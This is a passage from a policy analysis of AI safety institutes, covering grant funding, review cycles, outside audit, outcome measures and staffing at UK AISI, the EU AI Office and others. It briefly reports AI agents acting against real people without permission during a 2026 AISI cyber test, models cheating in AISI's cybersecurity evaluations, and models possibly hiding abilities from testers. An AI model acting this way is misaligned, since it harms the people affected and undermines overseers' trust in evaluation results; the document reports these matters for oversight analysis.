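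The researchers applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They had found more than 200 possible sources and examined 47 in detail. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African partners | Outsiders | 4 |
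| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or the team has none | 5 |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, wholly or partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The body that runs the test | 0 |

A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to doing it in the African countries.

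In Uhura, a project in the "dependent" group, African researchers used free credits from OpenAI to test models, including OpenAI's own, in six African languages. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its results, but OpenAI could have ended the project by withdrawing the credits. Another project, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of money and computing.

Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on advanced processors, and a South African university team used volunteers, its own computers and paid cloud services.

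Adan and colleagues also coded what each member of the international network did in its three published joint tests, producing 29 records. Britain and Singapore led parts of all three tests and ran models each time. The reports do not show Kenya or Canada running models in any of them. In the test of AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own system. The automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's experts could best spot errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring.

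Canada is much richer than Kenya, so income alone doesn't explain who ran the models. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did.

### Can project grants sustain a testing body?

Adan and colleagues conclude from these cases that project funding can produce a good single evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining a permanent capacity to evaluate. Testers have to follow models through updates and keep the experience they gain. All 12 projects relied on temporary resources, and none combined its own computing with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing.

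The argument is convincing about continuity, because tests like Zero Energy need replacing once a model solves them. The evidence on independence is more complicated. Sunbird AI scored highly while using a temporary grant, because the researchers treat a foundation grant as money the evaluator controls. A short grant can therefore give a team freedom while it lasts. The researchers also acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between resources and independence, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

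The 12 projects also include no permanently funded African evaluator for comparison. The joint tests allow a rough comparison, but the results are mixed. Britain and Canada both had standing institutes, but Britain ran models in every test and Canada ran none. Funding may not secure access either, as UK AISI found when the White House intervened.

Competitive, time-limited grants have advantages over a permanent laboratory that are hard for it to match. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so paying 60 teams to try different ideas makes more sense than asking one laboratory to choose. A funder can let a weak project end without dismissing anyone. It can also reach academics who would never join the civil service.

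Competition also takes up researchers' time. Australian researchers estimated that scientists spent about 550 working years preparing some 3,700 applications for a single round of health research grants in 2012, and only about a fifth of the applications succeeded. Longer support may produce better research. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and two other economists found that American biomedical researchers with flexible five-year support from a private institute published a larger number of highly cited papers than similarly accomplished researchers on shorter government grants. The institute chose people it expected to do exceptional work, though, so the length of the grant may explain only part of the difference.

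The body could reasonably pay for repeated work from its permanent budget and for new ideas through grants. The permanent budget should cover running a dangerous-capability test on every new model. A grant can pay for inventing a better test, but someone should decide before the work starts who will maintain the test if it succeeds. Outside teams that do repeated work could have five-year agreements, with renewal decided a year before the end so that staff don't leave while waiting for the decision.

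### When the funder judges its own grants

Suppose an official at UK AISI persuades her director to fund a university team's tool that searches for jailbreaks, and two years later it has found very little. If she writes the assessment, she has to judge her own decision, and a bad report could also put the fund's next budget at risk. The university team is unlikely to correct a flattering report because it will want another grant.

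The conflict can make a report misleading even if nobody lies. If six of the Alignment Project's 60 projects succeed, the institute can truthfully fill a yearly report with six success stories, and the report would look the same as if all 60 had succeeded.

In January 2026 Davidson published *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* on CIFAR's website and described the programme's 12 projects as groundbreaking. CIFAR had announced ten of them only seven months earlier, so most had had little time to make an impact. Funders routinely publish such publicity, but politicians deciding a programme's future may have little else to read.

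Canada's arrangement reduces the conflict of interest in choosing projects. CIFAR manages the research that investigators propose themselves, so a minister can't easily give the money to a favoured university. The arrangement doesn't remove the conflict in judging results, because CIFAR also wants its programme to look successful. Its reviewers may also have conflicts, since AI safety is a small field in which many experts have worked with the applicants. Reviewers should declare such links and leave the room when the panel discusses those applications. Panels can also recruit experts from abroad or from nearby fields such as computer security.

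An outside evaluator can judge the results if another body pays for the work and the funder can't change the report. The US Congress uses a limited version of this approach. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises many agencies for weak oversight of grants and requires inspectors general, including the Commerce Department's, to review grant and contract money. The inspectors check that agencies spend the money appropriately, so a grant for a tool that finds no jailbreaks could pass the review if the spending was properly documented.

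The funder should also define success in writing before each project begins, then publish every project's results, including the failures. For the jailbreak tool, success might mean finding at least five flaws that the developer confirms it had not known about. The funder could also set aside money for other teams to repeat the most important results. One per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would be £270,000, probably enough to repeat several.

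Money from AI companies needs its own rules. The Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models UK AISI tests. They pay for useful research, and their engineers know things that academics don't. But a company shouldn't be able to reject a project that might embarrass it, or delay publication except to fix a dangerous flaw. Pooling the contributions and letting a panel with no company employees make the final choice of projects would prevent most of this interference.

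A lottery can reduce favouritism and make a fund easier to evaluate. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began in 2022 to draw lots among small-grant applications that its assessors judged good enough. If a safety fund drew lots to choose 50 of 100 good proposals, an evaluator could later check how many of the losing teams did the research anyway. That would be better evidence than asking winners whether they needed the money, as the Canadian evaluators did with CIFAR's academic chairs. This check works only with a large number of proposals. In a round with eight winners, like Canada's in March 2026, one unusually good team could decide the result.

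## Evaluation cycles and outside review

If a safety fund drew lots among good proposals in 2027, the first useful comparison of funded and unfunded proposals might come in 2030, once the research had finished and somebody had studied it. By then, officials would be choosing grants for a very different generation of models, so even an accurate evaluation could come too late to affect their decisions.

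### How old is the newest finding?

Suppose evaluators start a study every *I* months and take *P* months to produce it, and their findings describe the programme as it was on the day they started. On the day of publication, the newest finding is *P* months old. It stays the newest until the next study appears *I* months later, when it is *P* + *I* months old. On average, then:

age of the newest finding = P + I/2

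If evaluations start every five years and take a year each, the latest findings available to officials are 42 months old on average, counting from the start of the evaluation, and 72 months old just before the next ones appear. If evaluations start every year and take two months each, the findings are eight months old on average and 14 months old at most.

Finishing each evaluation a month sooner reduces the average age of the evidence by a month, twice as much as shortening the interval between evaluations by a month. An office on the five-year cycle could reduce that age from 42 months to 36 by starting an evaluation every four years, or by finishing each one in six months instead of 12. The faster study is probably cheaper, since approvals and redrafting often take up much of the year.

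The formula is slightly too pessimistic when evaluators collect some of their evidence late in the study, and too optimistic when a minister withholds a finished report.

### How much AI changes in that time

In December 2026, a finding 42 months old would date from June 2023. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the most capable model and remained so for about a year. A finding eight months old would date from April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

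One way to measure the difference is the "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates, using data from the research non-profit METR, that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost fourfold in eight months and about a thousandfold in 42 months.

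The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has observed that rate for 42 months. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling every eight months for cybersecurity tasks, which would mean growth of about 38 times in 42 months. Evidence from a five-year cycle is badly out of date on either estimate.

The doubling times also depend on the testers' methods. UK AISI's estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. METR (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it moved to a larger set of tasks.

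Some measures of AI capability rise linearly rather than doubling at regular intervals. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises about nine points in eight months, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Another measure is how long a model stays the best. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A yearly evaluation would therefore miss several leading models. However, a new leader may be only slightly better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about three points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, but the margins of error on the two scores overlap widely. A small lead on a general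 index is also weak evidence that a model has become more dangerous.

Some findings about programmes remain useful even as the models change. ISED's finding that Canadian researchers waited a year or two for computers will still be useful to anyone planning a similar purchase in 2030, because the causes were approvals and scarce equipment. But a finding that a certain test separates dangerous models from harmless ones may be useless within months. A standing body can therefore reasonably use a slow evaluation to judge its purchasing, but it needs a much faster one to judge its tests.

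### Schedules that governments use

Canadian law requires federal departments to review each continuing grant programme every five years. ISED evaluated the AI strategy under this law and a Treasury Board policy, covering November 2020 to March 2025. It had evaluated CIFAR, including the strategy's first phase, in 2022, so the gap between evaluations was about three years. The later evaluation's cover is dated January 2025, but its evidence runs to the end of March, so it is unclear how long the work took.

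Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must check once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must evaluate the whole act. The yearly check seems sensible because new products could quickly make the lists incomplete. The evaluation of the AI Office has an obvious weakness, since the Commission is evaluating part of itself.

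British spending reviews set departments' budgets, so a poor result in one is more likely to have consequences than a poor evaluation. The government plans to hold them every two years, and the main phase of the 2025 review took about six months. But the Treasury looks at all public spending at once, so it is unlikely to give much attention to a £66 million institute.

The table applies the formula to these schedules, assuming 12 months of work for the Canadian and European evaluations and two months for the Trends Report, UK AISI's public summary of its test results.

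| Review | How often | Time to produce | Average age of newest finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme evaluation | Every 5 years | 12 months (assumed) | 42 months |
| Full evaluation of the EU AI Act | Every 4 years from 2029 | 12 months (assumed) | 36 months |
| UK spending review | Every 2 years | About 6 months | 18 months |
| UK AISI's Trends Report, if it were yearly | Every year | 2 months (assumed) | 8 months |
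| UK AISI's test of a single model | When it gets a model | Sometimes under 2 weeks | Depends on the next model |

The last two rows are model evaluations and the others are reviews of laws, budgets or programmes, so a government can't replace the slow reviews with the fast model evaluations.

### The Trends Report

For its first two years, UK AISI mainly shared its results with AI companies and the rest of government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 because it thought the public also needed evidence about the speed of progress. The report combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, for example, had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50%.

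The institute called these results "a snapshot in time", and one of them was soon out of date. The report gave about eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months, but it did not publish this figure until May. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend too. For about three months, then, the public estimate of progress was much slower than the institute's internal one.

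The institute said it aimed to publish "regular editions" but gave no dates. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes many tests of individual models but no second edition. Some of these tests were published quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the institute had published its evaluation by 5 May.

Single-model test results are more current than a trends report but harder to compare. A minister who reads that one model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts can't tell whether that is a large improvement. The Trends Report provides that kind of comparison, but it doesn't name the models or companies, so readers can't see which developers had the weakest safeguards.

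The institute now reports on its own performance less often. It published progress reports in February and May 2024, a review of its first year that November, and its next yearly review 13 months later.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, balances speed and breadth by publishing short updates between full reports. It published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates in between. Its *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covered only technical safeguards and risk management. A body could likewise update the parts of an evaluation that go out of date fastest without repeating the rest. Updates are most useful when evenly spaced, but these two came in October and November, after nearly nine months with nothing.

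### Do frequent reviews change what officials do?

The American government has tried both slow and fast reviews. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office, OMB, rated federal programmes with the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which asked about 25 questions on a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. OMB reviewed about a fifth of programmes each year, or each programme roughly once every five years, and eventually rated about 1,000.

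In the first round, about half the programmes were rated "results not demonstrated", usually because they had no good measures or no data. By 2008 fewer than a fifth had that rating. Some programmes had built better measures, but others may only have learned which answers OMB accepted, and the ratings don't distinguish between these cases. Congress largely ignored the tool, and the Obama administration dropped it.

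Moynihan and Lavertu's *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012) used surveys of US federal managers to study the effects of the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), the Bush administration's system for rating federal programmes. Managers who had been involved in PART were not much more likely to use performance data in their decisions. The results were similar for a 1993 law that required yearly performance reports.

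A 2010 law required agencies to choose a few priority goals, name an official responsible for each, and have senior leaders review progress every quarter. Moynihan and Kroll (2016), in *Performance Management Routines That Work?*, found that managers more exposed to these routines reported using performance data more. This is the best evidence that quarterly reviews can increase the use of performance data, which yearly reports didn't do.

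It doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, though, because the law changed the number of goals, the people in charge and the meetings all at once. A manager whose boss asks about a missed goal in front of colleagues has a strong reason to look at the data, and might have one even if the meeting took place twice a year. The managers also described their own behaviour, and good managers may both attend more reviews and use more data. Finally, using data is only an intermediate step, since a manager can study the figures every quarter and still run a bad programme.

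For an AI safety body, this supports holding a short quarterly meeting in which the head and the people responsible for a few goals discuss what has gone wrong. It gives little support for a quarterly written report with no specific audience.

### What short cycles cost

More frequent counts give noisier results because each covers fewer cases. Suppose UK AISI reports 20 serious flaws a year to companies, and each flaw has an 80% chance of being repaired. If it counts repairs once a year, the measured repair rate has about a 3% chance of being 60% or lower. If it counts every quarter, each count covers only five flaws, and that chance rises to about 26%. On average, about one quarterly count a year would then suggest a decline that hadn't happened.

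Changes in test methods can look like changes in AI. METR's new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models had not changed. Testers can reduce this confusion by running some old tests alongside the new ones for a while.

Frequent reviews also take up staff time. If 100 people each devote three days a quarter to collecting figures, that takes 1,200 working days a year, equivalent to more than five full-time jobs. Skilled testers are already scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all.

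The most serious drawback is that people start working to improve the indicator rather than what it is meant to measure. English ambulance services once had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) showed that some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside. A testing team with a quarterly target for repaired flaws is similarly tempted to look for small flaws that companies repair within weeks, and to put off the difficult study of whether a model hides its abilities from testers.

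### Reviews after an event

A body can avoid some of these drawbacks by reviewing its work on fixed dates and also after important events, such as a model solving the hardest test, the loss of access to new models, or an accident in the body's own laboratory.

The release of a new model is a poor trigger for a review by itself. If each model led for seven weeks, reviewing every new leader would mean about seven reviews a year, many of them about trivial improvements. Some important changes also happen without a release. UK AISI had already tested Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A rule based on test results would have triggered a review, for example one that required a review whenever a model first solves a test that testers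 had expected to remain unsolved for another year.

UK AISI has done something like an event-triggered review of itself. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The institute published an incident report, described changes to its security on 1 October, and on 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. This was much quicker than a yearly review, and publishing it took some courage. But the institute was investigating its own laboratory, so an outsider should also have checked whether staff had missed earlier warnings.

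Reviews held only after accidents are biased, because reviewers see a body at its worst and may recommend ever more caution. They also miss slow problems, such as a grant programme that funds slightly weaker projects each year but never has a crisis. Reviews on a fixed schedule are better at finding such problems.

The head of the body may prefer to call an event minor, so the triggers for a review should be in writing, and an outside auditor or parliamentary committee should be able to start one without the head's agreement. The review could begin with a two-page report, due within 30 days, on what happened and which earlier conclusions no longer hold. A full evaluation would follow only if the report showed a need for one.

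### Who should review the body itself?

No supreme audit institution appears to have published a performance audit of an AI safety institute by early December 2026. Auditors check the parent departments' accounts, which can show that the money went where the departments said it did. They have also studied AI strategies and agencies' use of AI. But nobody outside government seems to have had full access to an institute's plans, spending and results and then publicly judged its performance.

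Official accounts don't fill the gap. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), UK AISI's director, praised the institute's achievements only a few months after joining it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make decisions that take account of risk. It doesn't specify how many safeguards were strengthened or which decisions the findings informed.

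A national auditor is the easiest reviewer to arrange. The UK's National Audit Office chooses its own subjects, has a legal right to government documents and reports to Parliament. It is good at checking whether a body carried out its plan at a reasonable cost. By law it can't question the merits of the government's policy aims, so it couldn't conclude that UK AISI should work on different risks.

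Auditors would also need help with the science. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. A model that cheats may score high without the ability the test was meant to measure, and an auditor trained in accounting would probably not notice. The auditors could hire a few technical experts for the length of the study, provided they had no recent ties to the institute or the companies.

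Other safety institutes already have the technical knowledge to act as reviewers. Staff from Singapore's or Canada's institute could repeat some of UK AISI's tests and judge its methods. But these institutes work together and may soon need each other's help, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. They may also be unable to see secret results.

Peer reviewers also cannot make a government act. In 2007 a team of foreign experts organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency advised Japan to clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their responsibilities. The next full review of this kind took place in 2016, five years after the Fukushima accident. A peer review of an AI institute should therefore have a return visit scheduled before the first visit begins.

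### An evaluation office like the IMF's

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy, has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. The office doesn't report to the IMF's managers. The IMF's board, which represents member countries, appoints the office's director for a single six-year term, and the director can't take a job on the IMF's staff afterwards. The director therefore has little to gain by pleasing the managers. The office chooses its own topics and publishes its reports.

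The best-known report from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, published in 2011, explained why the IMF failed to give clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. The evaluators blamed groupthink among economists, departments that didn't share information, and a culture that discouraged staff from challenging their superiors. An outside auditor might have found the poor communication, but would have had more trouble judging the economics.

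The office shows that an organisation can pay for severe criticism of itself. But an outside panel found in 2018 that the office's work had too little influence and that follow-up on its recommendations was weak. Evaluators should therefore check later whether each recommended change took place, because managers can report an action as complete when they have only written a new guideline.

The other obstacle is that AI safety bodies have much smaller budgets than the IMF. The office costs around 0.5% of the IMF's budget. The same share of UK AISI's £66 million would be £330,000, enough for perhaps three or four people. For the US centre, with $10 million, it would be $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one person.

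A small body could share an evaluation office with others. In Britain, one office could cover UK AISI, the alignment grants and the AI work of several regulators, and answer to a parliamentary committee. Its staff would understand the tests, and no single body would control its budget. Until such an office exists, the National Audit Office could start an audit next year with a few borrowed scientists, which would be much better than nothing.

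### Scoring countries on paper

Researchers have begun to publish frameworks that score national AI governance. These frameworks help find gaps in a country's rules, but they could be mistaken for the missing outside review.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators. Sixteen countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven had them for resources and the ability to carry out policy, and only six for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Auditors found a similar pattern in AI strategies, where countries had plans and official bodies more often than the means to carry out the plans.

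The researchers used only public information, so a country that publishes its plans may score better than one that does the same work in secret. Contributors to the project included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how people judge AI rules. The conference warns against reading the results as a ranking.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter method, designed for seven countries and the EU. Scorers assess all of a government's official policies together and must tie each score to the passage that supports it. They also record missing evidence and the date they stopped searching. This lets another researcher check a disputed score. The framework measures what policies provide on paper, and the researchers make no claim about enforcement or results.

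Scores like these also go out of date. The World Internet Conference stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026. The next day, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, and the release soon showed how fragile Britain's access to models was. No British law or institution had changed, so even an up-to-date score might not have reflected the problem.

### Measuring outcomes without inviting tricks

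An outside reviewer will want to know what changed because of the body's work. Counts of tests and reports don't show this, and better measures are possible. But when a measure affects a budget, people have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way, so the reviewer should work out what that way is before adopting the measure.

| Measure | Cheapest way to improve the number | Check |
|---|---|---|
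| Share of reported flaws that companies repair | Report many trivial flaws | Outsiders grade each flaw's severity before the repair |
| Decisions that changed after a finding | Claim credit for decisions already made | Record the planned decision before the test result arrives |
| Hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards | Use less skilled attackers, or repeat attacks the company knows | A new outside team attacks with a fixed budget |
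| Days from finding a danger to warning those at risk | Start the clock late | Record the time automatically when the test ends |

The share of reported flaws that companies repair is the most natural measure, but also the easiest to distort. If the institute reports ten serious flaws and companies repair six, the rate is 60%. If it also reports ten trivial flaws, all of which companies repair, the rate rises to 80% with no gain in safety. Companies can also inflate the rate by blocking only the exact wording of a jailbreak, so testers should try several new versions of the attack before they count the flaw as repaired.

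Changed decisions matter more, but are harder to attribute. Suppose a hospital group delays buying an AI system after UK AISI finds a flaw in it. The group may have been about to delay anyway for lack of money. If it had written down its plan the week before, a reviewer could see whether the finding changed that plan. This is practical for large purchases and model releases, which normally have a written plan, but it won't work for a minister's gradual change of mind.

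The effort needed to break safeguards is a promising measure because UK AISI already collects it. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, so a count of broken systems would show no progress. But for two models released six months apart, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse. That is a real change in the world, and more informative than a count of reports. However, it doesn't show that AISI caused the change, and the comparison covers only two models, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

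Each measure can also fall because the institute is succeeding. If developers start looking for jailbreaks themselves because they know the institute will, the institute will find fewer flaws and count fewer repairs. A reviewer who saw only the falling total might recommend closing a body that was working well.

The numbers should therefore be a starting point for a closer look at a few cases. An auditor could take ten findings from the year's list and follow each from the test to what happened afterwards, reading the institute's messages and interviewing people at the companies. The auditor should draw the ten at random, because an institute that chooses its own examples can always find ten that make it look good.

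## Staff capacity

An auditor who traces a finding from the test to the repair will want to interview the person who ran the test. If that person has left and nobody else knows why they chose a particular attack, the auditor will struggle to tell whether the company fixed the whole problem. The institute can lose knowledge it needs even if its staff numbers stay the same.

Headcount is therefore only part of a body's staff capacity. Staff also need the right skills, enough time in the job to use them, and resources such as computers, software and security clearance. Each kind of shortage tends to damage different work.

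An understaffed body has to delay some of its work. Suppose examining a model takes four testers three weeks. A team of 12 can examine three models at once, so if five companies each release a model in the same three weeks, two of the models reach the public untested. Managers will probably also put off work that has no deadline, such as checking whether companies fixed the flaws found last year.

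An unskilled team may finish every test on time but misread the results. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, and less experienced testers might simply have reported the scores. Grant programmes also need skilled staff, because an official who can't judge a proposal has to rely on the applicant's reputation.

High turnover does the most harm to work that takes years, such as comparing models over time, monitoring long grants and earning the trust of a company's engineers.

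Good testers can miss a danger if they lack tools. A new version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the "Cooling Tower" attack. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, testers who have the resources for only two attempts have a 49% chance of seeing no success (0.7 × 0.7). With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 3%.

UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas the AI Office's plan for getting computing power remains unclear, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They add that renting it from a commercial cloud company could be a security risk when a test involves sensitive data. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that British security clearance is slow and restrictive, so experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in secret discussions, which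 would limit how much UK AISI can use their skills.

### How many people the bodies have

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said publicly in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI has since said that it has more than 100 technical staff, and Mint gave the same figure in September 2026. That figure is too imprecise to show how much the technical team has grown. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees, but that number probably covers only technical staff.

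The AI Office is smaller and has more kinds of work to do. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July 2026 a Commission official gave slightly different figures: 145 staff in total, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the unit for regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That week, Stan counted 36 people in the safety unit (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

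The office has grown more slowly than planned. Transformer reports that it had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Ten months later, its headcount had risen by fewer than 20. The totals don't show whether it hired too few people or lost existing staff.

The office may gain more posts, but reports conflict. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a "sandbox", in which companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion by 38 people as already under way in July. But Soares writes that the Commission had only proposed these 38 posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Nair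 (2026), in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*, reported more recruitment in September, on a little-known news site. Some of these plans probably overlap, so their figures should not be added together.

The US centre is probably the smallest of the three. If UK AISI has about 250 people and more than three times the US centre's staff, as Transformer's comparison suggested, the US centre has fewer than about 80. ABC News reported in November 2026 that staff had left the centre, but did not say how many. The plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House would take away more experience. But Reuters, citing the news site The Information, also reports that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

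### How many would be enough?

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the EU AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which together had 72 in July 2026. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

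All three proposals predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so none could draw on experience of enforcing the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues instead compare the office with METR, which employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, whereas the office has to deal with every kind of risk in the act. The comparison may overstate how stretched the office is, because METR spends much of its time inventing new tests. A regulator can require a company to run the tests and then check the company's work, which may take fewer people.

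The office can also take on less work so that it can do that work well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office's limited staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would leave smaller companies with little supervision, but they are less likely to have the most dangerous models.

### Pay and slow hiring

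Gardhouse and colleagues compared yearly base pay for technical jobs, most of them senior, and converted it all into US dollars.

| Employer | Base pay | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | Official EU salary grades |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 | Civil service pay bands and the institute's job advertisements |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Salaries METR offers for jobs such as research engineer |
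| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 | Salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mainly from London, Dublin and Munich |

The lowest British salary in the table is higher than the highest European one, but the gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay less tax. If an official in Brussels pays 20% tax on a $109,000 salary and a tester in London pays 31% on $126,000, each takes home about $87,000. The company figures come from people who chose to report their pay on a website, and they leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

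The British pay advantage is also limited to technical jobs, where skills are hardest to find. UK AISI pays its policy staff $49,000 to $74,000 and its lawyers $58,000 to $101,000, while the AI Office has the same pay range for everyone.

The AI Office may lose as many candidates to slow hiring as to low pay. Recruitment takes several months, and Transformer reports that some applicants take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. For example, the leader of its team that attacks models' safeguards is a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

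The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. His ability to get things done inside the Commission is valuable, but he needs a strong scientist working with him.

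The EU AI Office began looking for a lead scientific adviser in 2024 and still had none in September 2025. Petropoulos and Reddel argued against choosing an insider in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, because good scientists would be reluctant to work under a weak adviser. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduced Professor Abate, an expert on verifying and controlling AI systems, who has apparently taken the job. If so, the Commission followed Petropoulos and Reddel's advice, but only after searching for more than a year.

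Public bodies also compete with each other for specialists. Germany has proposed 100 posts for its national AI regulator. Two of the AI Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, and a British tester had gone the other way. In October 2026 the British government announced a new laboratory to detect biological threats with AI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The laboratory may well try to recruit UK AISI's biologists.

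### What turnover costs

Suppose people stay in a post for an average of *T* years, and the post is then empty for *v* years until a replacement starts. The newcomer takes *r* years to learn the job, with output rising steadily from nothing to normal, and so loses half of normal output over that period, or *r*/2. Each cycle lasts *T* + *v* years, which gives:

usable share of posts = (T − r/2) / (T + v)

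Suppose people stay two years, each vacancy lasts six months, and new staff do half the work of an experienced person during their first six months. Each post then yields 1.75 years of experienced work every 2.5 years, or 70% of its full capacity, so a body with 100 posts gets the work of 70 experienced people. If people stay four years, the share rises to 83%. With two-year stays, the body would need 119 posts to match that.

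| Average stay | Vacancy | Learning period | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 6 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 6 months | 78% |
| 3 years | 6 months | 6 months | 79% |
| 4 years | 6 months | 6 months | 83% |
| 2 years | None | 6 months | 88% |

Filling posts three months sooner is worth almost as much as persuading everyone to stay an extra year. Faster hiring could therefore be a cheaper improvement for the AI Office than higher pay, and the Commission wouldn't need to change salary grades across the EU civil service.

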